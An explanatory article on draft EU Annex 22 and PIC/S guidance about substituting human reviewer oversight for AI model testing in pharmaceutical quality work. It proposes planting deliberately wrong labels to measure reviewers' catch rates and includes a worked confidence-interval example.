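The draft EU Annex 22 treats a reviewer as part of the process a firm has to control. If a firm has tested a model less and relies on an operator's decision instead, it should monitor the operator "like any other manual process" and may need to have every output reviewed.

Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that a firm can test the model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer instead. He considers monitoring the reviewer harder, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that someone reviews consistently.

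The trade is risky for two reasons. First, reviewers can be consistent without being accurate, as when a specialist approves everything. Second, a firm learns what mistakes the model makes mainly by testing it, so a firm that tests less knows less about which errors to plant when checking whether reviewers catch them.

A firm could borrow a method from visual inspection, where people can be tested on vials with known defects. It would mix, say, 20 deliberately wrong labels a year into each deviation reviewer's ordinary work. If a reviewer caught 16, her estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 56 to 94 per cent. Twenty cases would be enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would give a much more precise estimate of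 the team's catch rate.

The firm could run the same test before it introduces the AI, to measure how well people classify deviations on their own. The no-decrease clause in the PIC/S draft would require that baseline anyway. If reviewers later caught only 30 per cent of the errors planted in the model's outputs, having them review every output would be a poor substitute for testing the model properly.
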